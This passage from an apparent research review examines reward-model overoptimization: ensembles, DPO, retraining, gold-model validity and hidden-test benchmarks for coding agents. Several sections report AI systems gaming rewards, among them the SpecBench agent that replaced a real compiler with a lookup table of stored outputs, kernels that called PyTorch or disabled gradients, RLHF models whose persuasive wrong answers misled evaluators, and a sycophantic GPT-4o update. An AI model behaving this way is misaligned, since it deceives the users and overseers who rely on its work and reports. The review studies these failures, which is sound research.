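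For the 44-million-parameter proxies under best-of-n, all three rules improved the final gold score over the average single proxy, by up to about 30 percent with correct labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The two conservative rules showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. The percentages compare scores at the end of optimization, so the gains may reflect both a higher peak and a later decline that the ensemble avoided. A developer who had stopped optimizing against the single proxy at its peak might have gained less from switching to an ensemble.

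Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The conservative rules reduced it but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, and at that strength the final gold score was much worse.

### Why the members share errors

An ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned their five proxies from one pretrained model on the same comparisons, so the proxies differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested how much variety this gives. The Google team pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preference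 data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 reward models performed almost identically on ordinary validation data. For summarization at the smallest size, their accuracy averaged 65.8 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3. They disagreed more once answers were optimized against one of them. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining with the one being optimized against also overrated the answers it scored highest, so their agreement was partly a shared mistake.

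Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles that shared pretraining. In best-of-n tests at the largest proxy size, judged by a larger T5 model, summaries chosen by a single proxy beat the unoptimized model's on 85.3 percent of prompts. When ensembles averaged their members' scores, those that shared pretraining reached 87.3 percent and separately pretrained ones reached 90 percent. Under reinforcement learning, the judge's scores eventually fell, most often for single proxies and least often for separately pretrained ensembles.

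Even those ensembles did not prevent all overoptimization. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, both with the ensemble as the reward model and with three of its five members individually. Only about 8 percent of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers. Summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected. When Eisenstein and colleagues optimized for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains little that can be wrong.

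Their explanation is that ensemble members disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, where the disagreement is a useful warning, but may all extrapolate the same trend far from that data. Optimization pushes the policy into that distant region, where the members agree and a penalty on disagreement has no effect. Subtracting the variance therefore protects against one faulty proxy, but not against a bias that all the members share from the data or the pretraining.

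The source of the labels partly explains why the two papers reach different conclusions. Coste and colleagues labeled their data with a gold model of the same general kind as the proxies, and ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found explicit reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. They describe their own conclusions as more negative.

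### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The amount by which training has raised an answer's probability acts as an implicit reward. With no separate proxy for the policy to exploit, one might expect the peak to disappear.

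*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows that these algorithms can also overoptimize. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the constraint on divergence. Quality rose and then fell as divergence grew. With loose constraints, it peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B model began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

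The withheld signal here was GPT-4's judgement of whether a summary was better than the one in the dataset. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so these data don't distinguish between the two.

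The mechanism appears in a toy case with one prompt and three possible answers. Suppose one annotator prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third. DPO's training loss is at its minimum if the model gives the first two answers equal probability, but also if it always gives the third. The comparisons constrain only the relative probabilities of the compared answers, so training can move probability onto answers that nobody examined without changing the loss. Training statistics are therefore poor warnings of overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward on the comparisons had little or no correlation with the win rate.

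### Retraining, and reweighting old labels

Gao and colleagues predicted that k rounds of retraining would add β·d·log k to the gold score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. They used the AlpacaFarm gold model that Coste and colleagues had used. In each round, the current policy answered each of 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new proxy was trained on them before another 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

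Retraining reduced overoptimization. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence for policies that restarted from the original model. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained in every design.

The benefit came partly from fresh data and partly from more data. A proxy trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons avoided the collapse, and one trained on the comparisons from all rounds did better, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Ensembling the proxies from different rounds, or averaging their weights, gave no significant gain over using the newest proxy, though ensembles of larger proxies came closer to the result of training on all rounds.

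Wolf and colleagues' best arrangement breaks both assumptions of the k-round formula. It resets the policy to its starting point every round, so distances do not add up, and its proxies improve as comparisons accumulate, so α and β may change. The arrangement closest to the formula, which kept training the latest policy, performed worst, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied during prolonged optimization.

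That is a loose test of the formula, because the predicted gain comes from short rounds that stop before overoptimization, and here the policy was already overoptimized when it entered later rounds. It still undercuts the prediction in practice, because a developer without a gold score does not know when to end a round, and a new proxy does not reliably repair an overoptimized policy.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get the benefit of retraining without new labels. They retrain the proxy on the old comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the policy has become more likely to write. If the policy has become twice as likely to write each of the two answers, the pair counts four times as much. On Reddit summarization with a 1B policy, this method's win rate against reference summaries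 was 73.6 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for standard reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs.

The reweighting may account for only part of the gain. Raw weights vary too much to use, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into about 1.007. They also changed the KL penalty to measure divergence from the latest policy instead of the original. In a separate single-run comparison, changing the penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from the new penalty, which did not change the proxy.

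### What a gain on a chosen yardstick proves

These works differ in who supplied the labels and who judged the results:

| Work | Source of the labels | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | 70B Nemotron reward model | The same model |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B AlpacaFarm reward model | The same model |
| Wolf and colleagues | 7B AlpacaFarm reward model | The same model |
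| Ackermann and colleagues | 8B Skywork reward model | The same model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | People | Larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons; PaLM 2 |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | People | GPT-4 |

When the same gold model labels the training data and judges the results, a higher gold score shows that a method recovers that model's preferences better from a limited number of labels. It can't reveal faults in the labels, because the judge has the same faults. It also doesn't measure how closely gold scores track what people want.

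The sizes of the gains cannot be compared across papers. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so a percentage improvement depends on where the researchers set the zero. Ackermann and colleagues' gold scores are −8.62 for standard reinforcement learning and −7.28 for their method, and a percentage computed from these would be meaningless. Win rates avoid this problem, but they depend on which answers serve as the opponent. We therefore cannot use Coste and colleagues' 75 percent gain and Ackermann and colleagues' 10.7-point gain to rank ensembles against reweighting.

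The choice of judge can also change how much overoptimization a single experiment appears to show. Eisenstein and colleagues worried that their larger T5 judge would share the proxies' errors because it had learned from the same comparisons, so they also had PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data, compare answers. Ensembles beat single proxies under both judges, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning than T5's did, with win rates that fell as divergence grew.

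Ackermann and colleagues repeated their experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, and their method again won, by 70.4 percent to 57.0. The gain is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one gold model. But each judge still scored a policy trained on its own labels. A stronger check would have each model score the policy trained on the other's labels.

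## How well a gold reward model stands in for human judgement

A gold reward model's scores are useful outside an experiment only if they change as people's judgements would, and those judgements are useful only if they reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues measure the mismatch between the proxy and the labels it learned from. Their experiments do not capture the mismatch between the labels and what the people giving them intended, and they call this the main limitation of their work.

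Their example of a mismatch that a gold model doesn't capture is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, because the people judging it preferred attempts that seemed to succeed. A proxy that predicted their choices perfectly would reward the appearance of grasping, and so would a gold model trained on the same choices. There would be no gap between the proxy and gold scores, even though the hand was not holding the ball.

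### Errors that the judge and the proxy share

Gao and colleagues also warn that their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings, for instance because reward models' scores are substantially correlated with one another. Their gold model and its proxies were all GPT-3 models with the same architecture, whereas people judge answers very differently from reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found, using ensembles, that reward models with shared pretraining tend to overrate the same answers. A gold model that shares its proxy's errors will give high scores to answers the proxy overrates, where a person might object.

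A shared preference can have the same effect between models that have nothing else in common. If the people who trained the gold model preferred long, confident answers, its labels pass that preference on to every proxy trained on them.

If a proxy model shares the gold model's errors, comparing their scores can understate how much the proxy overestimates quality. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 across answers. The gold score is true quality plus an error with variance 0.5, and the proxy score is the gold score plus a separate error, also with variance 0.5. True quality and the two errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with a proxy score of 4, the average gold score is 3 and the average true quality is 2. Researchers comparing the two scores would measure an overestimate of 1, when the actual overestimate is 2.

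In this example, true quality at least keeps rising with the proxy score. But when the proxy and gold models make errors in the same direction as they extrapolate, the gold score can keep rising while true quality falls, so the gold curve peaks too late or not at all. This may be why Eisenstein and colleagues saw less reward hacking with their T5 judge than with PaLM 2.

### Human ratings at rising levels of optimization

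The most direct check is to have people rate the optimized answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two years before the gold-model experiments. They trained a reward model on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a range of policies against it, varying the KL penalty so that some optimized lightly and others heavily. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

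Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimization against the reward model. As optimization increased, their preference fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

True reward also rises and then falls when people are the judges. The experiment doesn't show whether Gao and colleagues' formulas hold for human ratings, because it tested one early reward model and fitted no curve. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the project's training set alone.

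Stiennon and colleagues also tried to keep the second mismatch, between the labellers' judgements and the researchers' own, small. In an earlier project on the same task, labellers had often disagreed with the researchers and had liked summaries that copied heavily from the post. The labellers rated the resulting summaries as good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. A gold model trained on those labellers' judgements would have given the summaries high scores.

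Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent. This is about as close as labels can get to the researchers' standard, because the researchers apply it inconsistently themselves. Checking labels against researchers' judgement is feasible for short summaries, where the researchers can read the post and decide for themselves. Stiennon and colleagues say that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour.

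"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also tested ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. On summaries from models trained only to imitate human-written ones, ROUGE picked the same winner as the labellers about 57 percent of the time. On summaries from the policies trained on human feedback, it agreed with them about 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing. Those policies had not been optimized for ROUGE, so it was effectively a withheld signal, yet it still lost what little validity it had once the answers changed. A gold model's agreement with people on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show that it will agree with them on optimized ones.

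### Splitting human data, and simulating it

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic built a held-out reward signal from existing human comparisons. They split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against one reward model and scored the policies' answers with both. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for optimization gave higher average scores than the held-out one. Larger reward models withstood optimization better than smaller ones.

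This design catches errors caused by chance features of one half of the data, but not errors common to both halves. Such errors can arise because the same pool of crowdworkers made the choices, and Bai and colleagues let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit. The point where the two scores separate is therefore a late estimate of where overoptimization starts, since people may have stopped seeing any improvement earlier. Bai and colleagues also left honesty out of their explicit aims, partly because they expected other methods to teach it better than pure human feedback.

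One of their results does support the synthetic experiments. Early in every run, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later saw nearly the same pattern in their proxies, so a proxy trained on a gold model's labels seems to behave much like one trained on human labels, at least in the scores it gives.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) went further and replaced the annotators with language models, then compared their choices with those of real people. The simulated annotators agreed highly with the human ones and shared human biases, such as preferring longer answers and lists. Those biases are useful for research on how policies exploit labels, because a simulation without them would hide the failures that real labels cause. But a simulated judge will also approve of padding for the same reason a hurried person does, and its high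 agreement with people is no evidence that it won't.

*AlpacaFarm*'s simulation was imperfect in other ways. Some biases appeared only in the simulated annotators, and the human judgements used for comparison came from 13 crowdworkers. The training settings that worked best with simulated feedback differed from those that worked best with human feedback, so the exact stopping point from a simulated run may not suit a real one. *AlpacaFarm* also assumes access to a judge much more powerful than the models under study. Researchers working with small models can find such a judge, but the developer of the most capable model available cannot.

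### When people approve of wrong answers

All of these experiments treat human choices as the standard. Measuring how far those choices can drift from what people want requires tasks with a known right answer that the human evaluators can't see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. They check a proxy against a withheld signal, as the gold-model design does, but here the proxy is human approval and the withheld signal is the answer key.

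In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Several people working without a time limit had already established the correct answer. Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models, one learned from human verdicts on similar arguments and one from general preferences collected on Arena.

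The second task was programming. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The answer key was the benchmark's tests, 34 per problem on average. There was too little human data to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the evaluators' correlation with one another (0.63). Actual correctness had a correlation of 0.49 with their verdicts.

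After reinforcement learning, approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely moved. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
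| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the wrong answers were. Lack of effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the change, because they used the full three minutes both times on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

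In the reading task, the trained model invented more persuasive evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong choices. In programming, it wrote wrong programs that passed all of the evaluators' tests, although neither the evaluators nor their tests were used in training. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent. Evaluators caught the untrained model's program because it failed the first test they wrote. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which led the evaluators to rely more on tests.

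Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the answer keys. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, this was because nothing rewarded the model for explaining its answers well. The evaluators therefore missed a real improvement, as well as seeing a false one in the earlier results.

### What the critique of the reading experiment leaves standing

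In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the passages to fit a limit of 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by sounding right. Their retrained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

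They then repeated the experiment that used the general reward model, this time with a newer language model (Llama 3.1). They asked it to reason before answering and gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the proxy score increased, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original setup.

The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their own control run doesn't support this. When they kept the newer model and cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy rose, so the change of model or the added reasoning must have played some part. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other reading setting or the programming task. For programming, they found that the code cut off 30 to 35 percent of the problem descriptions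 and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators struggled to read.

The critique badly weakens the reading task's support for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it does much less to undermine what the experiment showed about the evaluators. They had the whole passage, while the model usually lacked the relevant part, and after training they still approved about two thirds of the wrong answers in the last column of the table. Even before any reinforcement learning, their error rate was above 40 percent, when guessing between the two options would give 50 percent. A gold reward model trained on verdicts like these would have been a poor standard however accurately it reproduced them.

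### A proxy for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, wrote their proxy by hand instead of learning it from people. It is a weighted sum of the number of legal citations in an answer (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the answer's length (0.3). They chose these features because a lay reader might take them for expertise, but they didn't test this on readers. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The answer key had no influence on training.

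Over the run, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while accuracy on 320 questions kept out of training fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent. It fell on all 16 kinds of question. Accuracy fell because the model increasingly left out the final yes-or-no line that the instructions required, not because it started giving wrong answers. The share of responses with that line fell from 90.0 to 10.9 percent.

Part or all of this may be an artefact of the setup. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that point. By the second half of training, the average response was about 250 tokens, so the limit may have cut off the final line. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet distinguish this from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. They tested one model with one random seed. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7 percent of the time, up from 55.6 percent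 before training, but this is based on about 35 answers, and the same figure fell on a smaller set of questions.

The study also shows that the usefulness of a withheld signal depends heavily on how researchers score it. During training, Sahoo and Shenk logged a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and this score stayed flat near zero while the proxy climbed. Before training, 50 percent of responses were right and 40 percent wrong, for an average of +0.10. Afterwards, 7.2 percent were right and 3.7 percent wrong, for an average of about +0.04. The model had almost stopped answering, but its score was close to what it had been when it answered at chance, so the collapse showed up only in plain accuracy.

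Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect answers that merely look lawyerly. It used the same three features as the proxy, with length dominating. By the end of training nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. They conclude that such a diagnostic has to be structurally independent of the proxy. The same advice applies to choosing a gold model, although it is usually harder to see what two reward models have in common than what two formulas do.

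### The GPT-4o update of spring 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in production systems. They attribute those cases to feedback from users rather than from paid annotators. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic.

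In its own account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests, which compare users' responses to the new and old versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results.

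OpenAI wrote that, once the update was in wide use, the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Although the people in the A/B test took no part in training, the test was not a fully withheld signal, because it measured whether users liked the answers and the update had been optimized partly on users' ratings. It could have caught a reward model that misjudged users' tastes, but it was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at pleasing them. The testers' unease came from a different kind of judgement, and OpenAI had no metric for it to weigh against the favourable results. Afterwards the company said it would be willing to block a release over such concerns even when the A/B tests looked good.

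## Code that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones

When a model writes code, hidden tests can serve as the withheld signal. They don't depend on a rater's preferences, because each test only compares the program's output with the expected output.

### One feature per visible test, several per hidden test

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and revise their own work. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent has to build a complete piece of software. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a parser for the JSON data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and the visible tests, which it can run after every revision.

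Each visible test covers one feature. In the database task, one test selects rows, another joins two tables and another groups rows. The hidden tests combine these features. A hidden query might join employees to departments, group the result by a column from the join, and filter the groups. The specification requires such combinations and includes a warning that people will use the software this way, so the hidden tests add no new requirements. Zhao and colleagues also wrote a reference solution for each task that passes both suites, which shows that the hidden tests can be passed.

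Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates, which they call the reward hacking gap. One agent's database passed all of its visible tests and 35 percent of its hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find columns that the join had produced. They do not consider this deliberate cheating.

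The gap is hard to interpret without the visible score, because code that fails every test also has a gap of 0. This happened in the C compiler task, where some agents produced compilers that did not work at all. The number of hidden tests ranges from 11 for the database to 299 for the compiler, so a single hidden test moves the database score by 9 points.

### Model capability and task size

Zhao and colleagues ran three agent programs about 2,000 times in all. Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode used several models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. Visible scores were close to 100 percent for every model, but hidden scores varied widely, so a developer who saw only the visible scores could hardly have told the best model from the worst. Claude Code's visible and hidden scores differed by 43 to 48 points under all three search methods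 they tested.

Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, and even the strongest had some gap. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge and a crude measure of programming ability. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so its gap almost equals the share of hidden tests it failed. The trend therefore also fits a simpler explanation, that weaker models write buggier code.

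The gap also grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (their abstract gives 28). The trend is loose, and size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000.

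They explain the trend by the number of connections between features, which grows much faster than the number of features. An agent can get each feature right by itself and still never build the shared structure that would let them work together. The make-up of the benchmark suggests another contributor, because the larger tasks do not come with more visible tests:

| Size of reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
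|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The long tasks have almost nine times as much code per visible test as the short ones, so the 27-point slope cannot separate the effect of size from that of thin testing. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of feature combinations, the gap shrank on some tasks and grew on others.

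Long tasks also give agents more opportunity to look for exploits. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long coding tasks, recorded at least one attempted exploit on 15 of the 20 tasks that its researchers audited. The agents had hours to inspect files and tests, and some attempts took more than 30 steps. The attempts used between 5 and 45 percent of the tokens that an honest run needed on the same task. None earned any reward, so well-defended tests can withstand agents' attempts to exploit them.

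### The compiler that looked up its answers

The most extreme case in SpecBench came from the C compiler task, where Codex worked inside a search program called AIDE. AIDE treats every version of the software as a node in a tree. At each step it picks a promising version, has the agent use it to draft, debug or improve a new one, and scores the new version on the visible tests. At the end it keeps the version with the highest visible score.

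Partway through the run, the agent wrote a real 7,900-line compiler. It passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Both scores were mediocre, but the gap between them was only 10 points, and the compiler could translate many programs that were not in the visible tests.

Later in the same run, the agent instead used GCC, a standard C compiler already on the machine, to run the visible test programs. It stored each program's output in a 2,900-line table, keyed by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the program's text. The finished "compiler" hashes whatever program it receives, looks up the hash in the table, and writes out code that prints the stored output, without ever analysing the program.

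The version that used a lookup table passed 97 percent of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones, because the hidden tests used programs that were not in the table. AIDE kept this version because it scored higher on the visible tests than the alternative, which passed 53 percent.

The trick is the same as in the sorting function that stored three answers, but here a search chose it over a genuine compiler that the same agent had written earlier in the run. If AIDE had stopped earlier, the user would have received that compiler, which passed 43 percent of the hidden tests. Continuing to optimize the visible score reduced the hidden score to zero, which is overoptimization in the strict sense.

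Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. No search method avoided large gaps for every agent. Zhao and colleagues compared AIDE with two simpler methods. Linear repeatedly revises one version and returns the last, while Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score. With Codex, Autoresearch gave the largest gap and AIDE gave the best hidden score. With OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap. Extra search steps did not reliably reduce the gap. The typical gap never reached zero, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew as the search went on.

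### Faster kernels that don't speed up training

An earlier study by the same group, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measured the effect of longer search more directly. Its agents had to improve existing code instead of building software from scratch. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, running every combination of model, task and agent setting three times, with 100 steps of tree search per run.

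One set of 43 tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU kernels, which are small programs that carry out a single operation, such as a normalization step in a neural network, on a graphics processor. The agent saw how much faster its kernel ran in isolation than the standard PyTorch version. The researchers then measured training speed with the kernel inside a full model, a result the agent never saw. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was faster in isolation but training was no faster, or if the kernel failed in the full model. For example, disabling gradients speeds up a kernel by reducing its work, but training needs the gradients.

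The other tasks were ten problems from ALE-Bench, which calls for programs that find good approximate solutions to problems such as scheduling and packing. The agent could see its score on a limited set of instances, and the researchers also scored it on the full hidden set. Reward hacking here meant overfitting, with scores improving on the visible instances but not on the full set.

Across all their experiments, 73.8 percent of the kernel optimizations and 46.8 percent of the ALE-Bench ones showed a gain on the proxy without a real gain. Without any attempt to prevent hacking, the rates for each model were:

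| Model | GPU kernels | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The ALE-Bench figures come from only ten problems, and Gemini's is uncertain by about 19 points either way. GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often on kernels and most often on ALE-Bench, so the study doesn't support ranking the models by a general tendency to hack.

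The rule for kernels probably also produces some false alarms. Suppose an operation takes 1 percent of the training time and an agent legitimately makes it ten times faster. Training then takes only 0.9 percent less time, which ordinary variation between measurements could hide. The rule would then count the kernel as a hack, although the agent did what the proxy was meant to encourage.

The result most relevant to overoptimization is that, on the kernel tasks, the gap between success on the proxy and success on the real measure grew from 26.4 percent at step 10 to 57.8 percent at step 100. The researchers think the early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and later steps increasingly select exploits.

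Some of that increase may come from how the study counts hacks. A task can count as a hack only after the agent has improved the proxy, and after ten steps the agent may have done that on only a few tasks. As more tasks show a proxy gain, the share of hacks can rise even if each gain is as likely to be real as before. The figure at step 100 is also lower than the overall hacking rate of 73.8 percent, which suggests that the two use different denominators, but the study doesn't explain the difference. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than either percentage.

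The researchers also tried to reduce hacking by making the agent review its own history for signs of it. Without review, the hacking rate on kernels was 78.5 percent. Triggering a review after 15 percent of steps lowered it to 61.5 percent, but reviews after 10 or 20 percent of steps did not help, so the improvement at 15 percent could easily be noise. Reviewing after each notable gain in the proxy lowered the kernel rate to 59.1 percent but raised the ALE-Bench rate from 44.1 to 64.8 percent.

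More selection does not always produce more hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applied the kernel test to a succession of agents that had improved their own harness, the software around the language model. Selection used a numeric grade on other kinds of task. The hacking rate on kernels fell from earlier agents to later ones, although the grade did not measure hacking. The test covered only 38 pairs of kernel and training setting, so each pair changes the rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the researchers did not identify which changes caused the fall. In the earlier study, by contrast, the agents selected on the same kernel score they were gaming.

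### Search steps and the gold-model curves

In these experiments, the score on the hidden tests replaces the gold model's score. The number of search steps is the closest equivalent to KL divergence as a measure of optimization pressure.

Steps are a much rougher measure, because one step may fix a typing error and the next may rewrite the program. The best-of-n formula doesn't apply to them, since each step of a search builds on earlier ones. If 100 steps were independent attempts, the formula would put the chosen program about 3.6 nats from the agent's ordinary output, compared with 1.4 nats for 10 attempts. Neither study measured the divergence directly.

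Also, a reward model's score can keep rising, but the pass rate on visible tests stops at 100 percent. Once several versions pass every visible test, the pass rate gives the search no way to rank them, even if their true quality differs.

Neither study fitted a formula to the number of steps, so neither could test one on later steps the way Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula on larger values of n. The 27-point slope in SpecBench relates the gap to the size of the task, not to how hard the agent optimized.

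The gap between visible and hidden scores can also widen while the program is still improving. If the visible score rises from 60 to 100 percent while the hidden score rises from 50 to 60, the gap grows from 10 points to 40. The hidden score clearly fell for the lookup-table compiler, but that was one run. A coding equivalent of the gold curves would plot the hidden score itself, averaged over many tasks, against a measure of optimization.

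### Training on a reward that the model can tamper with

Search doesn't change the language model, but training can make the model regularly use a trick that earned reward on one task. Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program such as a test suite determines whether an answer earns reward.

*Kevin* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a model to write GPU kernels, shows how reward hacking can start. A 7-billion-parameter model often gamed the reward by calling the PyTorch implementation that it was supposed to replace. If a model can't write a correct kernel, the hacked attempts may be the only ones that earn any reward, so training reinforces them strongly. A more capable model with 32 billion parameters still avoided some of the work. On tasks that required merging several operations, it merged the easy ones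 and left the compute-heavy ones in PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task based on the game Countdown, where a player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives two files and returns edited versions of both. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other contains the function that checks the answer. The researchers could measure the true result exactly and spot the hack by reading the code.

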